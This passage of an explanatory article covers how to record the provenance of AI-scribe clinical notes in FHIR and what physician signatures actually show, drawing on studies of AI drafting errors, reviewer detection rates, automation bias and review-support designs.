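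      "who": { "reference": "Practitioner/physician" }
    }
  ],
  "entity": [
    {
      "role": "source",
      "what": { "reference": "DocumentReference/call-recording" }
    },
    {
      "role": "derivation",
      "what": { "reference": "DocumentReference/note-prompt-7" }
    },
    {
      "role": "derivation",
      "what": { "reference": "DocumentReference/scribe-model-card" }
    }
  ]
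}
```

The `entity` list is the most useful part for a reader who doubts the entry. It shows that the only patient data the AI received was the recording of a phone call. The AI had no photograph or earlier examination, so the finding under "Skin examination" can't describe something a clinician saw. The AI label on the finding can't show this, so a reader has to open the provenance record to notice it.

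HL7's example also names the clinician as the prompt's author. That would be wrong here, because the vendor wrote the template and the physician may never have seen it. The record should name the vendor instead, which the `entity` field allows.

The physician's entry is harder to get right. HL7's example lists the human as a `verifier`, but if the software adds that role whenever someone signs, it creates the same false assurance as an automatic clinician-review code would. The record also gives one time for the AI's work and none for the physician's.

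### What the approving person did

The base FHIR standard has separate role codes for an author, a verifier, an attester and a legal authenticator, who accepts legal responsibility. It defines an author as the party that originated the content and is therefore responsible for it. This definition fits a physician who types a note but not an AI scribe, which can originate a note without being responsible for it. When an AI is recorded as the author, the record has to assign responsibility to a person through one of the other roles.

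The AI Provenance profile lets a record identify the AI system and the human approver but doesn't ensure that it does. An agent's type is optional, so a record can name a physician without indicating what the physician did. Each agent can have only one type, so if the physician both checked the note and vouched for it, the record can list them twice, once as verifier and once as attester.

Signatures have their own vocabulary. FHIR takes its list of signature purposes from ASTM E1762, a US standard for authenticating health information electronically. The list has eighteen purposes, of which these matter most for AI drafts:

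| Purpose | Meaning in the standard | Use with AI drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Author | The main or only author signs | Fits a clinician who wrote the entry |
| Source | An automated data source signs, such as an ECG machine | Closest fit for an AI scribe |
| Verification | Someone verifies the information, as when a physician countersigns a spoken order that a nurse wrote down | Fits a clinician who checked the draft |
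| Validation | Someone accepts an entry into the record, as when a senior physician signs a student's examination | Closest fit for vouching |
| Review | A person, device or algorithm has reviewed or filtered data before it enters the record | Easy to misread |

Under the standard's definition, a program that reformats incoming data can provide a "review" signature, although most people would take that signature to mean that a clinician read the note. A hospital that wants to show that a clinician checked an entry should use "verification" instead.

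Since the 1990s, the US drug regulation 21 CFR 11.50 has required signed electronic records to show the signer's printed name, the date and time, and the meaning of the signature, "such as review, approval, responsibility, or authorship". All three must appear wherever a person can read the record, including on a printout. The rule covers records that the FDA requires, for example in drug manufacturing, but not ordinary hospital notes. A hospital could still adopt it cheaply. If a note were faxed, the dermatologist would still see a printed line reading "Dr. Lee, responsibility", but would not receive the metadata.

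The hospital rule has no equivalent, and most notes end with "signed by" and a name. A physician who signs vouches for the note, but that line is the same whether the physician compared the whole draft with what the patient said or signed without scrolling down to read it.

A stated meaning helps with this only if the signer has a real choice. If the software fills in "verification" for everyone, the record gains a word and no information. A provenance record of the signing should contain at least the following:

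| What to record | Where it goes in FHIR | The rash note |
|---|---|---|
| The exact version the person approved | `target` | Version 1 |
| When the person opened it and when they signed | `occurred`, as a period | 10:14:05 to 10:14:25 |
| Who the person was | `agent.who` | The physician |
| Whether they checked it, vouched for it or both | `agent.type` | Attester only |
| Which parts they checked | `target`, with a path | None |
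| What they checked those parts against | `entity` | Nothing |
| What they declared by signing | `signature.type` | Validation |

The software can fill in the first three rows automatically. The physician has to supply the rest, perhaps by choosing from "checked against my own examination", "checked against the recording" and "not checked". The last option is necessary because without it, people who checked nothing will pick one of the others. Some will do so anyway, especially if they expect trouble for being honest, so an answer is the signer's claim and doesn't prove that they checked.

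All of this fits into existing FHIR fields, but not into a single record. The targets of a provenance record apply to every agent in it, so if the physician vouches for the whole note but checks only the medication list, the check needs its own record. A record that lists only a person can't conform to the AI Provenance profile, which requires an AI agent, so it has to be an ordinary FHIR provenance record. A program that searches only for records with the AIAST reason will not find it.

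openEHR, another open specification for health records, handles some of this more neatly. Its attestation contains the person, the time, a reason such as authorization or witnessing, and the items that the person vouches for, which by default are the whole version. It can also be marked as pending, so that a system can show that a draft still awaits approval. Optionally, it includes an image of what was on the screen at signing. That image would settle whether the physician could see a particular sentence, although not whether they read it. openEHR's attestation has no dedicated field for what the person checked the entry against.

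### What a cryptographic signature proves

Most EHR signatures are database entries. A logged-in clinician clicks a button, and the system stores the name and time. FHIR also allows a signature to consist of a person, a time and a purpose, without cryptography. Anyone who can alter the database could in principle alter such a signature.

A cryptographic signature is harder to forge. The software computes a hash, a short string of characters that changes completely if a single letter of the text changes. It then combines the hash with the signer's private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that this private key produced the signature and that the text hasn't changed. A certificate from a trusted body links the public key to a named person.

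If the check succeeds, the reader knows that the text is unchanged and that someone with access to the physician's key signed it. How much the signature shows about who signed depends on how well the hospital controls the keys. Many systems keep the keys on a server and use them on the clinician's behalf after login, so anyone at a computer the clinician left unlocked can produce a valid signature. The signing time comes from the signing system's own clock unless an independent service certifies it.

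The signature on the rash note would pass all of these checks, because the words "Not tender" were signed with the physician's key and nobody has altered them since. It would pass whether the physician studied the note for ten minutes or never looked at it. The signature can even make a false finding seem more authoritative, because a reader may take "digitally verified" to mean that someone verified the contents.

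The signature's coverage also has gaps. The software signs the stored data, but the physician sees the EHR's display of those data, which may hide a section behind a menu. FHIR also offers a signing method that leaves out the entry's metadata, so that servers can add their own labels later without breaking the signature. The AI label is part of the metadata, so under that method someone could delete it and the signature would still be valid.

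Signatures are more informative if the AI scribe signs as well. The scribe could sign its draft as a "source" with its own key, and the physician could sign the final version. Anyone could then compare the two texts to see which words changed, without trusting the hospital's or the vendor's account of the draft.

### Why AI agents need their own identity

In the examples so far, the AI has only written a draft and a person has entered it in the record, but an AI agent can make the entry itself. In the rash case, for example, an agent could have ordered the dermatology referral directly. The simplest setup would be to let the agent use the physician's login, which already has the right permissions.

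A hospital shouldn't let an AI agent place orders through a physician's login. The EHR and the audit log would record the physician as the person who placed each order. If the agent placed a hundred wrong orders overnight, investigators could not separate them from the physician's own. The hospital also could not shut the agent out without locking out the physician. CMS's guidance to hospital inspectors bars people from lending a signature stamp or code to a colleague, and the same reasoning applies to software.

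The agent should instead have its own account. The sample Device in HL7's guide shows how to connect that account to the record. Its identifier comes from the EHR's list of client IDs, the names under which programs log in. A hospital that does the same can match every entry the agent writes to the login used to write it. The identifier `scribe-client-01` in the rash example has this purpose.

An agent often works for a particular person, and the record should show that too. RFC 8693, an internet standard from 2020 for exchanging login credentials, distinguishes two ways to arrange it. With impersonation, the program receives the person's rights and other systems can't tell the two apart. With delegation, the program keeps its own identity, and the credential names both the program and the person it represents. FHIR has a field for the same purpose, `onBehalfOf`:

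```json
"agent": [
  {
    "type": { "coding": [{ "code": "author" }] },
    "who": { "reference": "Device/referral-agent-1-3" },
    "onBehalfOf": { "reference": "Practitioner/physician" }
  }
]
```

Delegation also lets the hospital limit what the agent may do. An agent that arranges referrals doesn't need the physician's authority to prescribe opioids. For most agents, a sensible limit is to let them draft an entry but not finalize or sign it. The credential should expire when the task ends.

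`onBehalfOf` only shows whose authority the agent used. The physician may have asked for one referral, or may have switched the agent on months earlier and forgotten about it. If the physician later approves the order, that approval needs its own entry, as it does for a note. When an agent runs on a schedule and no individual starts it, `onBehalfOf` can name the hospital, and the `policy` field can point to the document that permits the task. Someone at the hospital should own that document so that investigators can trace an agent's error to a responsible person as well as to the organization.

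Linking an entry to the AI system and its human approver will probably matter more soon. Epic plans to connect outside agents to its software in 2027, and ONC says in its final rule (2026) that future certification should favor FHIR interfaces that "move beyond read-only interactions", so that outside software can write to records as well as read them. ONC also hopes to see FHIR combined with newer standards, including the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting language models to other software.

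HL7 has so far said little about AI agents. An earlier build of its guide listed details of the process that a reader might want to know, including exchanges between several agents, the tools an AI called, and safeguards against undesired actions. The corresponding list in version 1.0.0 includes only human reviews.

### Chains of AI systems

The record for the rash call lists the AI scribe as one system, but the scribe contains at least two, a speech recognition system and a language model. Either could have introduced the error.

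At the August meeting that Health Samurai wrote up, Nikolai Ryzhikov, the company's chief technology officer, raised a similar case: a voice agent that phones patients and fills out a questionnaire from their answers. Gino Canessa, an engineer at Microsoft, said this would take three provenance records, one each for transcribing the call, extracting the answers and filling out the form. John Moehrke acknowledged that the guide doesn't address such chains and promised to add a note putting them out of scope for this version. FHIR allows one Device to refer to another, but the guide has no instructions for describing a chain this way.

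Malte Sussdorff's system, used in two German practices, shows one way to manage without rules. It saves the transcript, with a provenance record, separately from the language model's suggestions. When the doctor approves a suggested entry, the system saves that entry with its own provenance record. Sussdorff said that connecting the guide to the product took about an hour with an AI coding agent, and implementing the change took a day. That is encouraging for other small developers, but it is the developer's own account of a small rollout. Sussdorff gave no figures on how often doctors open the records or whether they have found any errors that way.

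The general method is to make the output of each step the `entity` of the next. For the rash call, one record would have the transcript as its target and the recording as its source, and a second would have the finding as its target and the transcript as its source. An investigator can then trace "Not tender" backward. The transcript contains nothing about tenderness, so the language model, not the speech recognition, must have added the words. If the transcript had contained them, the investigator would have to listen to the recording, if the hospital had kept it.

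The referral letter also needs a record. If that record's `entity` list includes the note, a program can find the letter when the physician amends the note and warn that the dermatologist has the old version. If the software wrote the letter from the recording alone, the program has to connect the letter to the note through the recording used for both. A record's `target` can list many entries, so a note with twenty findings needs only one record for each step that produced them.

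## How much checking a signature represents

In the rash case, the provenance record shows that the physician signed the note twenty seconds after opening it. Most records don't include this timing, so a later reader has to guess how much checking a signature represents. Researchers have measured how often AI drafts contain errors and how many of those errors reviewers find, but rarely both in the same study.

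### How often AI drafts contain errors

In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial AI scribes, mostly in August 2026. Of these consultations, 57 were recordings of British primary care clinicians with actors as patients, 45 were simulated American outpatient visits, and the researchers wrote the other 40. The scribes produced 565 notes in total, including two versions of each note from one product.

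The researchers also used AI to find the errors. A model went through each note twelve times, looking for one kind of failure in each of the first eleven passes and for anything else in the twelfth. It proposed 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to pursue. The same model and one from another developer then checked each of these against the note and the transcript. They were told to reject a proposed error if they could find any defensible reason to do so, and a third model settled disagreements. This left 618 findings in 177 of the 565 notes (31.3%). Some are the same mistake found in several passes, and by one estimate there are about 265 distinct errors.

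The largest group concerned allergies and medications. In one consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, and the note recorded an aspirin allergy. A doctor who relied on that note might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. The scribes also made up patients' names and sexes when the recording left them unclear. A hospital's own record would usually supply those details. Excluding invented identities and dates lowers the share of notes with a failure to 24.8%.

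Two of the three products described physical examinations in notes of telephone calls, an error that occurred in ten consultations. One closely resembles the rash case. The clinician said they would normally examine the patient at this point but couldn't, yet the note described the rash under physical examination. Fox and colleagues don't know how many of their other consultations took place by telephone, so they can't say how common this error is.

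The figure of 31.3% depends heavily on how strict the reviewer is. The researchers told the stricter of the two models to review 115 of the notes again, using the standard an informal reviewer would apply before signing. With the same model, notes and transcripts, the share of proposed errors that it upheld rose from 9.3% to 79.0%, and the share of notes with at least one error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%. A vendor's error rate therefore means little unless the vendor also discloses how its reviewers decided what to count as an error.

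Two clinicians checked samples of the possible errors without knowing which ones the models had accepted. A physician on the research team upheld 20 of 21 accepted errors, and an outside clinician upheld all 12. But they also judged all 13 of the rejected errors in their samples to be genuine. Either the models were too strict, or clinicians tend to agree when shown a possible error.

Physicians in real clinics report fewer problems. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, 2026) describes a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes in July and August 2024. The physicians rated 356 of their own drafts and found accidental omissions in 18%, hallucinations (content the AI made up) in 11.5%, and nothing wrong in 68%.

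Nineteen of the drafts (5.3%) contained an error that the physician thought could cause serious harm if left uncorrected. One included an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan, and another wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes. These physicians were volunteers and could report only the errors they noticed, so the true rates may be higher. On the other hand, the software is now more than two years old.

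Stanford's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) reports on a ten-week pilot in a 24-bed hospital unit, where 11 physicians received AI-drafted summaries by email every morning. In feedback on 100 drafts, the physicians reported omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%. They rated 88 drafts as harmless and one as likely to cause moderate harm. That draft stated that the patient had switched from intravenous to oral antibiotics, but omitted that the treatment was complete and that the oral drug was a preventive measure for another condition. Independent reviewers later concluded that the draft posed no risk, so even clinicians who know about an error can disagree about how much it matters.

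A physician who checks AI drafts carefully will often find something to correct, but seldom anything dangerous. This makes it harder to stay alert for the few errors that matter.

### What editing shows

Hospitals can easily measure how much of a draft the physician changed. In the Davis pilot, the vendor supplied this figure for 960 notes. Physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 143 notes (14.9%) unedited.

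The data don't show whether physicians read those 143 notes. A physician who reads a correct draft twice and one who signs it without scrolling down both produce an edit rate of zero. The physicians found nothing wrong with about two thirds of the drafts they rated, so a careful reader would leave many drafts unchanged. Compared with that two thirds, 14.9% is surprisingly low, which suggests that physicians also changed many acceptable drafts, perhaps to match their own style.

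An edited note doesn't prove that the physician read all of it either. A physician can correct the patient's age in the first line and sign the rest unread. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one physician to 69.3% for another, but this could reflect writing style, or how well the software suited the specialty, as much as how carefully each physician checked the notes. Ear, nose and throat specialists changed a median of 34.4% of the words, while family doctors changed 8.3%.

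Another approach is to ask clinicians how much they check. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues, 2026) surveyed staff at a hospital in Timișoara, Romania. Of the 126 respondents, 56 used generative AI for documentation at least once a week, mostly ChatGPT rather than a purpose-built AI scribe. On average, they reported checking 70.3% of the outputs line by line before putting them in the record. Nearly two thirds had come across at least one AI error that could have affected a patient.

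Users who trusted the AI more reported checking less of its output. Those who had seen a significant error reported checking 74% of it, compared with 64% for the others. Seeing an error may not have caused the extra checking, since people who check more also find more errors. The unchecked outputs may have been low-risk ones that users reasonably skimmed. But people tend to overstate how much they check, so the 70% figure is probably too high.

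### How many errors reviewers catch

Biro and colleagues tested this more directly in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025). They gave 20 primary care physicians 18 messages from fictional patients, each with an AI-drafted reply to review, edit and send. Four of the drafts contained errors. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the physicians missed an average of 66.6% of the faulty drafts, and only one physician corrected all four.

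Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the errors. One reply misspelled a drug name, and another gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The last treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug, and only five of the 20 physicians caught it. Even so, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the drafts, and 75% considered them safe to use.

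The study also shows that an edit is weak evidence that a physician caught the error in a reply. At least 65% of the physicians missed each error, but only 35% to 45% sent each faulty reply unedited. So for each faulty reply, at least a fifth of the physicians edited it but left the error in.

The study was small, with only four errors. The physicians may have been less careful than usual because no real patient was at risk, or more careful because researchers were watching. They also had no earlier contact with these patients, whereas a physician reviewing a visit note was at the visit and may remember what happened.

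Reviewers did somewhat better when they had the full source text. In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) had three clinicians compare AI summaries with the original conversations or hospital notes. In the 38 reviews without software help, the clinicians identified 50.4% of the omissions and removed or rewrote 47% of the sentences that the source didn't support. Individually, they identified 70%, 63% and 20% of the omissions, so the results may depend a great deal on who does the review.

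All three clinicians were co-authors of the paper, and an AI model determined what counted as an omission. Only about 15% of the passages the clinicians marked as missing met the model's standard for an omission. Some of the apparently poor detection is therefore probably disagreement about what a summary should include.

Review can work much better than this. O'Kane and colleagues cite a study of notes produced by speech recognition, in which human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Misheard words are probably easier to catch than a language model's mistakes, because they often make a sentence read oddly, while a language model's mistakes usually come in fluent, plausible sentences.

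### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Researchers first described it in aviation and later in medicine. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

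When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists rated 19.8% of the mammograms correctly, compared with 79.7% when it was right. Very experienced radiologists did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The readers had the image in front of them and were generally capable of rating it, so they seem to have deferred to the wrong suggestions over their own judgment.

Something similar probably happens with notes. A physician who writes a note from scratch has to recall what happened during the visit, while one who reviews a draft only has to check whether anything looks wrong, and a fluent draft makes it easy to conclude that nothing does. Biro and colleagues' study can't show how large this effect is, because all the physicians worked from AI drafts and some might have made the same mistakes on their own.

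Biro and colleagues also suspect that the physicians paid less attention because most of the drafts were correct. If they are right, more accurate AI scribes could lead physicians to review drafts less carefully. Suppose a physician signs 20 notes a day. If one draft in 20 contains a serious error, the physician will get about one a day, which is a reason to keep looking. If only one in 500 does, errors will be five working weeks apart on average. By then the physician may have stopped looking and will miss a larger share of the remaining errors. Patients could still be better off, because the drafts would contain far fewer errors.

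### Why omissions may be harder to see

An omission is harder to notice than a false statement, which the physician can see on the screen and compare with what they remember. Suppose the patient with the rash had also mentioned starting a new antibiotic the week before, and the AI scribe left it out. The note would still seem complete, and the physician would notice the gap only by remembering the antibiotic unprompted or by checking each fact in the transcript against the note.

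AI reviewers have this difficulty. In a companion paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) took accurate notes and either removed one fact or added or altered one. They then measured how reliably a reviewing model scored the flawed note lower than the original, with 0.5 being no better than chance. Eight versions of the reviewer scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered facts but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. Models did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, but they still caught only 25% to 37% of the notes with omissions.

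The evidence on human reviewers is less clear. According to the companion paper, the physicians in Biro and colleagues' study caught omissions about as often as factual errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each, but they could see the patient's message next to the draft. A physician who signs a visit note in the evening often has only memory to compare it with, and may have seen 19 other patients that day. Omissions are probably harder to catch then, but this is an inference from how review works, and nobody seems to have tested it well.

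### How long it takes to read everything

Suppose a physician sees 20 patients a day and each note is 500 words long. Reading all 10,000 words would take about 42 minutes at 240 words a minute, which is close to the average of 238 that Brysbaert (2019) calculated for English nonfiction in *How Many Words Do We Read per Minute?*

Suppose the physician also checks each note against a transcript of 2,000 words, roughly the length of a 13-minute conversation. The transcripts add 40,000 words, or about 2 hours and 47 minutes of reading, which brings the total to almost three and a half hours a day.

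This estimate assumes that the physician reads every word once, at a steady speed, without stopping to correct anything or look something up. Dense medical text takes longer, but an experienced physician can skip standard phrases. Measured times suggest the estimate is about right. In Bedi and colleagues' study, clinicians took an average of 11.4 minutes to compare an unassisted summary with its source and edit it, which would come to 3 hours and 48 minutes for 20 documents. In simulations that O'Kane and colleagues cite, clinicians needed 4.5 minutes to edit a draft note, or an hour and a half for 20.

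A physician with a full clinic can therefore read every note, though doing so is demanding, but can't check every note against its transcript. Under normal conditions, a signature likely means at most that the physician read the note and it matched what they remembered. Twenty seconds is enough to read about 80 words, so unless the rash note was very short, it didn't get even that much attention.

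The time savings that make AI scribes attractive can conflict with careful review. In Stanford's pilot, physicians thought they saved more than ten minutes per discharge summary, but computer logs showed a saving of at most three minutes. The researchers think revising a draft felt easier than writing one. The small saving is mildly reassuring, because physicians who signed the summaries unread would probably have saved much more. But it should also worry hospitals that expect large savings, since the quickest way to achieve them is to check less.

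### How many errors might remain

A residual error is one that remains after a person has reviewed and signed the entry. As a rough illustration, if 31 of every 100 drafts contain a failure, as in the census of three AI scribes, and reviewers miss two thirds of them, as in the study of patient messages, about 21 of the 100 signed notes would still contain an error. A physician who signs 20 notes a day would sign about four that contain errors.

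The result depends mainly on what counts as an error, as other starting points show:

| Starting estimate | Drafts with an error, per 100 | Left if reviewers miss two thirds | Left if reviewers miss half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious errors reported by physicians (Taylor) | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Strict AI review, without invented identities and dates (Fox and colleagues) | 25 | 17 | 12 |
| Strict AI review, all failures (Fox and colleagues) | 31 | 21 | 16 |
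| Lenient AI review (Fox and colleagues) | 97 | 64 | 48 |

These figures are estimates, not measurements of signed notes. The calculation combines errors in visit notes with detection rates for errors that researchers planted in short messages, and it assumes that reviewers catch every kind of error equally often. It also treats each note as either fixed or not, although a physician may catch only some of the errors in a note. Physicians who were at the visit might catch more than a third of the errors in their notes, or they might catch fewer than the physicians in the message study did, because notes are longer and the source is rarely on the screen. To get a measured figure, a hospital has to compare a sample of its own signed notes with the recordings.

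### Two precedents for signing in bulk

People in other industries have signed more documents than they could read. After the US housing crash, mortgage companies needed sworn statements to foreclose on homes in many states. The signers swore they had personal knowledge of the facts of each loan. In sworn testimony that became widely known in 2010, Jeffrey Stephan of GMAC Mortgage described signing about 10,000 foreclosure documents a month without reading them in full. With 21 eight-hour working days a month, this leaves about one minute per document. Notaries certified the signatures without seeing Stephan sign. The practice became known as robo-signing.

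GMAC halted evictions in 23 states that September, and other large lenders also paused foreclosures. In 2012, GMAC's parent company and four other mortgage companies agreed to a settlement of about $25 billion with the federal government and 49 states over robo-signing and other abuses. Yet most of the unread documents may have been right about the main point. In their *Interagency Review of Foreclosure Policies and Practices* (2011), federal regulators examined about 2,800 foreclosure files and found that the borrowers were seriously behind on their payments, although some of the foreclosures should not have gone ahead. Even when the facts were correct, it was a problem that the signers had sworn to knowledge they didn't have.

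The other precedent involves physicians at Cigna, a large US health insurer. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) reported in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (ProPublica and The Capitol Forum) that software compared each claim's diagnosis with a list of the tests and procedures Cigna accepted for it, then sent mismatches to the company's doctors, who could reject them in batches. According to internal documents, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, enough time to read about five words at 240 words a minute.

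Cigna disputed the report. It said the system sped up payment for common, inexpensive tests, and that patients had received the care before a doctor reviewed the claim. Members of Congress demanded information from the company, and patients filed a proposed class action against it in 2023. In 2025 a federal judge in California allowed part of the lawsuit to proceed.

A physician who signs an AI-drafted note can check it better than the signers at GMAC and Cigna could check their documents, because the physician was at the visit. But being there only helps if the physician reads the note. In both scandals, the number of signatures and the time available for each were strong evidence that nobody had read the documents. Hospital software can produce the same figures for notes, and an unusually fast signature is better evidence of an unread note than a lack of edits.

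### Human-written notes also contain errors

Defenders of AI scribes can fairly reply that the notes they replace had errors too. Grattan and colleagues found copying errors in most of the physician-written intensive care notes they reviewed. In the companion paper, Fox and colleagues used AI to compare 98 clinician-written notes with transcripts of the same consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, with an average of 10.7 in the British notes and 7.1 in the American ones. Missing facts were the most common kind in the British notes. No clinician confirmed these counts, and a good note leaves things out on purpose, so they are upper limits. But they show why it would be wrong to assume a rate of 0% for physicians when judging the 31.3% for AI scribes.

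Direct comparisons mostly favor physicians, although the differences are often modest. In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), 22 physicians judged summaries of 100 hospital stays without knowing whether a physician or an AI had written them. They rated overall quality about equally but found more errors in the AI summaries. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, eight clinicians made a similar blinded comparison of 292 pairs of Dutch summaries. They found the AI summaries about as correct but less complete, and trusted them less often. *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* compared ward-round records for patients with acute poisoning and found that records from two AI models were more likely than physicians' records to contain something very harmful.

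| Documents | Measure | AI | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| US discharge summaries | Errors per summary | 2.91 | 1.82 |
| Dutch discharge summaries | Trusted by both reviewers | 85.3% | 95.5% |
| Ward-round records for poisoning | High potential for harm | 3.1% and 2.0% | 0.8% |

The poisoning figures come from only 15 harmful records, so the exact rates are uncertain. In the US comparison, the average error was about equally harmful whether an AI or a physician had made it. The AI's summaries scored worse overall for potential harm than the physicians' summaries, but both scores were low.

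In a Veterans Health Administration study reported in the trade magazine RT, 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of the same five primary care visits, and 30 blinded raters scored the human notes higher in every case. AI did better at writing one-line patient summaries, which blinded reviewers in *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments* rated as more accurate and complete than those by physicians.

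These studies compare human writing with uncorrected AI drafts, but a hospital files drafts after a physician has reviewed them. Even weak review might close much of the gap. If physicians caught only a third of the errors in the US discharge summaries, the AI's average would fall from 2.91 to 1.94, close to the physicians' 1.82. The one-third detection rate again comes from the study of patient messages. None of these studies compared signed AI-drafted notes with signed human-written notes from the same clinic, which is the comparison a hospital needs.

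## Approving records in large volumes

A physician with a full clinic can't compare every AI draft with its source, and if a hospital requires it, physicians will mostly sign drafts without checking them. It is more realistic to focus review where an error would do the most harm, and to measure how many errors reviewers catch.

### Confirming the riskiest items one by one

A hospital can require the physician to confirm each high-risk item separately, such as a drug dose, because an error there can injure a patient within hours. It can let one signature cover the rest of the note, including details such as the date of an old sprain, where an error rarely matters.

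Medicines and allergies belong in the high-risk group because other clinicians act on them directly, and because Fox and colleagues found that they accounted for the largest group of AI scribe errors. Examination findings are high-risk because AI scribes sometimes invent them. Treatments are also high-risk. In one consultation, two of the products Fox and colleagues tested recorded a treatment as given although the clinician had explicitly retracted it. Consent statements, such as "risks explained, patient agrees", are high-risk because they describe the physician's own conduct, which a reviewer who wasn't there can't confirm.

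In the rash case, the software could have displayed the question "Did you examine the patient's skin today?" The physician would have known the answer at once. The drafted finding was easier to miss because it read like any other skin examination.

Omissions are harder to catch because a list built from the draft can't include what the draft left out. Fixed questions partly solve this. If the AI scribe omitted an antibiotic the patient had just started, the physician could spot the false line "New medicines: none" instead of having to notice that something was missing.

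Confirming six items per note, at five seconds each, would take a physician ten minutes a day for 20 notes. The bigger problem is that a physician who clicks "confirm" 120 times a day will probably stop reading. The confirmation list should contain only new or changed items, with nothing ticked in advance. The software can also leave out items that need confirmation. If the AI puts a penicillin allergy in a paragraph about the patient's childhood, the software may not classify it as an allergy and so won't prompt the physician to confirm it.

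Some checks don't need a person. For example, the EHR usually records whether a visit took place by telephone, so it can hold back any examination section in a telephone visit's note until the physician explains how they examined the patient.

### Linking each sentence to its source

Checking is faster if the reviewer can see the evidence for a sentence without searching for it. Yuan, Rui and colleagues (2025), in *LCDS*, describe a system that does this for AI-drafted discharge summaries:

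1. The software splits the summary and the patient's records into sentences and gives each sentence in the records its own ID.
2. A language model takes each summary sentence and returns only the IDs of the record sentences that support it.
3. When the reviewer clicks on a summary sentence, the software highlights the record sentences with those IDs.

The model returns only sentence IDs, so it can't make up a supporting quotation, and the reviewer always sees the record's own words. But the model can still pick the wrong sentence. It also looks for support after the summary is written, so the highlighted passage may not be what the summary was based on.

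Linking each sentence of a note to the relevant passage in the transcript could save a lot of reading. If a note has 30 sentences and each links to 20 words of transcript, a reviewer reading 240 words a minute could read all the linked passages in two and a half minutes. Reading a full 2,000-word transcript would take more than eight minutes.

In the rash note, "Not tender" would have no link, because nobody mentioned tenderness. That missing link may be the most useful thing the system can show, so it should be easy to see. The words "red, scaly patch" would link to the patient's statement that the rash was red and flaky. A physician who compared only the wording might approve the sentence without noticing that it came from the patient and doesn't belong under physical examination.

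Links from the note to the source don't reveal omissions either, because omitted material has no sentence in the note to link from. The software could also mark every part of the transcript that the note doesn't use, but much of that would be small talk, and the reviewer would have to search through it for any remark that mattered.

Yuan and colleagues tested their system on 150 records from 15 hospital departments. Medical experts gave GPT-4o's summaries an average score of 53 out of 100 when it worked within the system and 31 when it used only step-by-step prompting. The researchers didn't measure how often the links were correct or whether reviewers who used them caught more errors. Links could make reviewers less careful, because a sentence with a source attached looks reliable even if no one opens the source.

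### Using a second AI as a checker

An AI checker can review all of a hospital's notes, which no group of clinicians could do. VeriFact compares each statement in an AI-written summary of a hospital stay with the patient's record. According to Fox and colleagues, Chung and colleagues (2026) found that VeriFact's best configuration agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of the statements.

That agreement is impressive, but it depends partly on how many of the test statements were false, and it doesn't measure how well the checker catches errors. In another study that Fox and colleagues cite, 50 doctors found made-up content in 1.47% of the sentences in AI-written notes. On a set like that, a checker that approved every sentence would agree with the doctors more than 98% of the time while missing all the made-up content. A buyer should ask what share of false statements a checker flags and how many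 of its flags are false alarms.

False alarms take staff time to review. In a preprint by one AI scribe vendor, an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the notes, while clinicians working without it found them in 6.2%. At the higher rate, a hospital with 10,000 notes a month would have to recheck about 2,440, which would take 81 hours at two minutes each. Some flags would be real errors that clinicians had missed, and others would be too minor to matter.

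The choice of model also has a large effect. Fox and colleagues gave two AI reviewers the same strict instructions, and one found failures in 27.8% of the sampled notes while the other found them in 54.8%. Using the second model to back up the first, with a third to break ties, changed the result by only about one percentage point. Paying for several checkers may therefore add little, depending on how the hospital combines their answers.

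AI checkers are weakest at catching omissions. In the companion paper by Fox and colleagues, they missed most omissions, so a note that passes an AI check may still leave out the patient's most important symptom.

An AI checker is therefore more useful for pointing physicians to doubtful statements than for approving notes. The provenance record should list the checker as software that ran an automated check, not as the verifier.

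### What reviewer activity can show

Hospital software can also monitor the reviewers. The available signals differ in what they can show and in how easily someone can fake them:

| Signal | What it can show | How someone can fake it |
|---|---|---|
| Time the note was open | A very short time rules out a full reading | Leave the note open while doing something else |
| Scrolling | Whether the end of the note ever appeared on screen | Flick to the bottom |
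| Edits | The physician looked at the edited passage | Change a comma |
| Opening a linked source | The physician called up the evidence for a sentence | Click without reading |

The time spent on a note before approval is most useful for finding notes approved too quickly to have been read. A long time proves little, because a physician could spend ten minutes reading carefully or talking on the phone. Scrolling adds little evidence when the whole note fits on the screen. Opening the source for a high-risk item is probably the best of these signals because it's at least part of a real check, although a physician who remembers the visit clearly may not need to open it.

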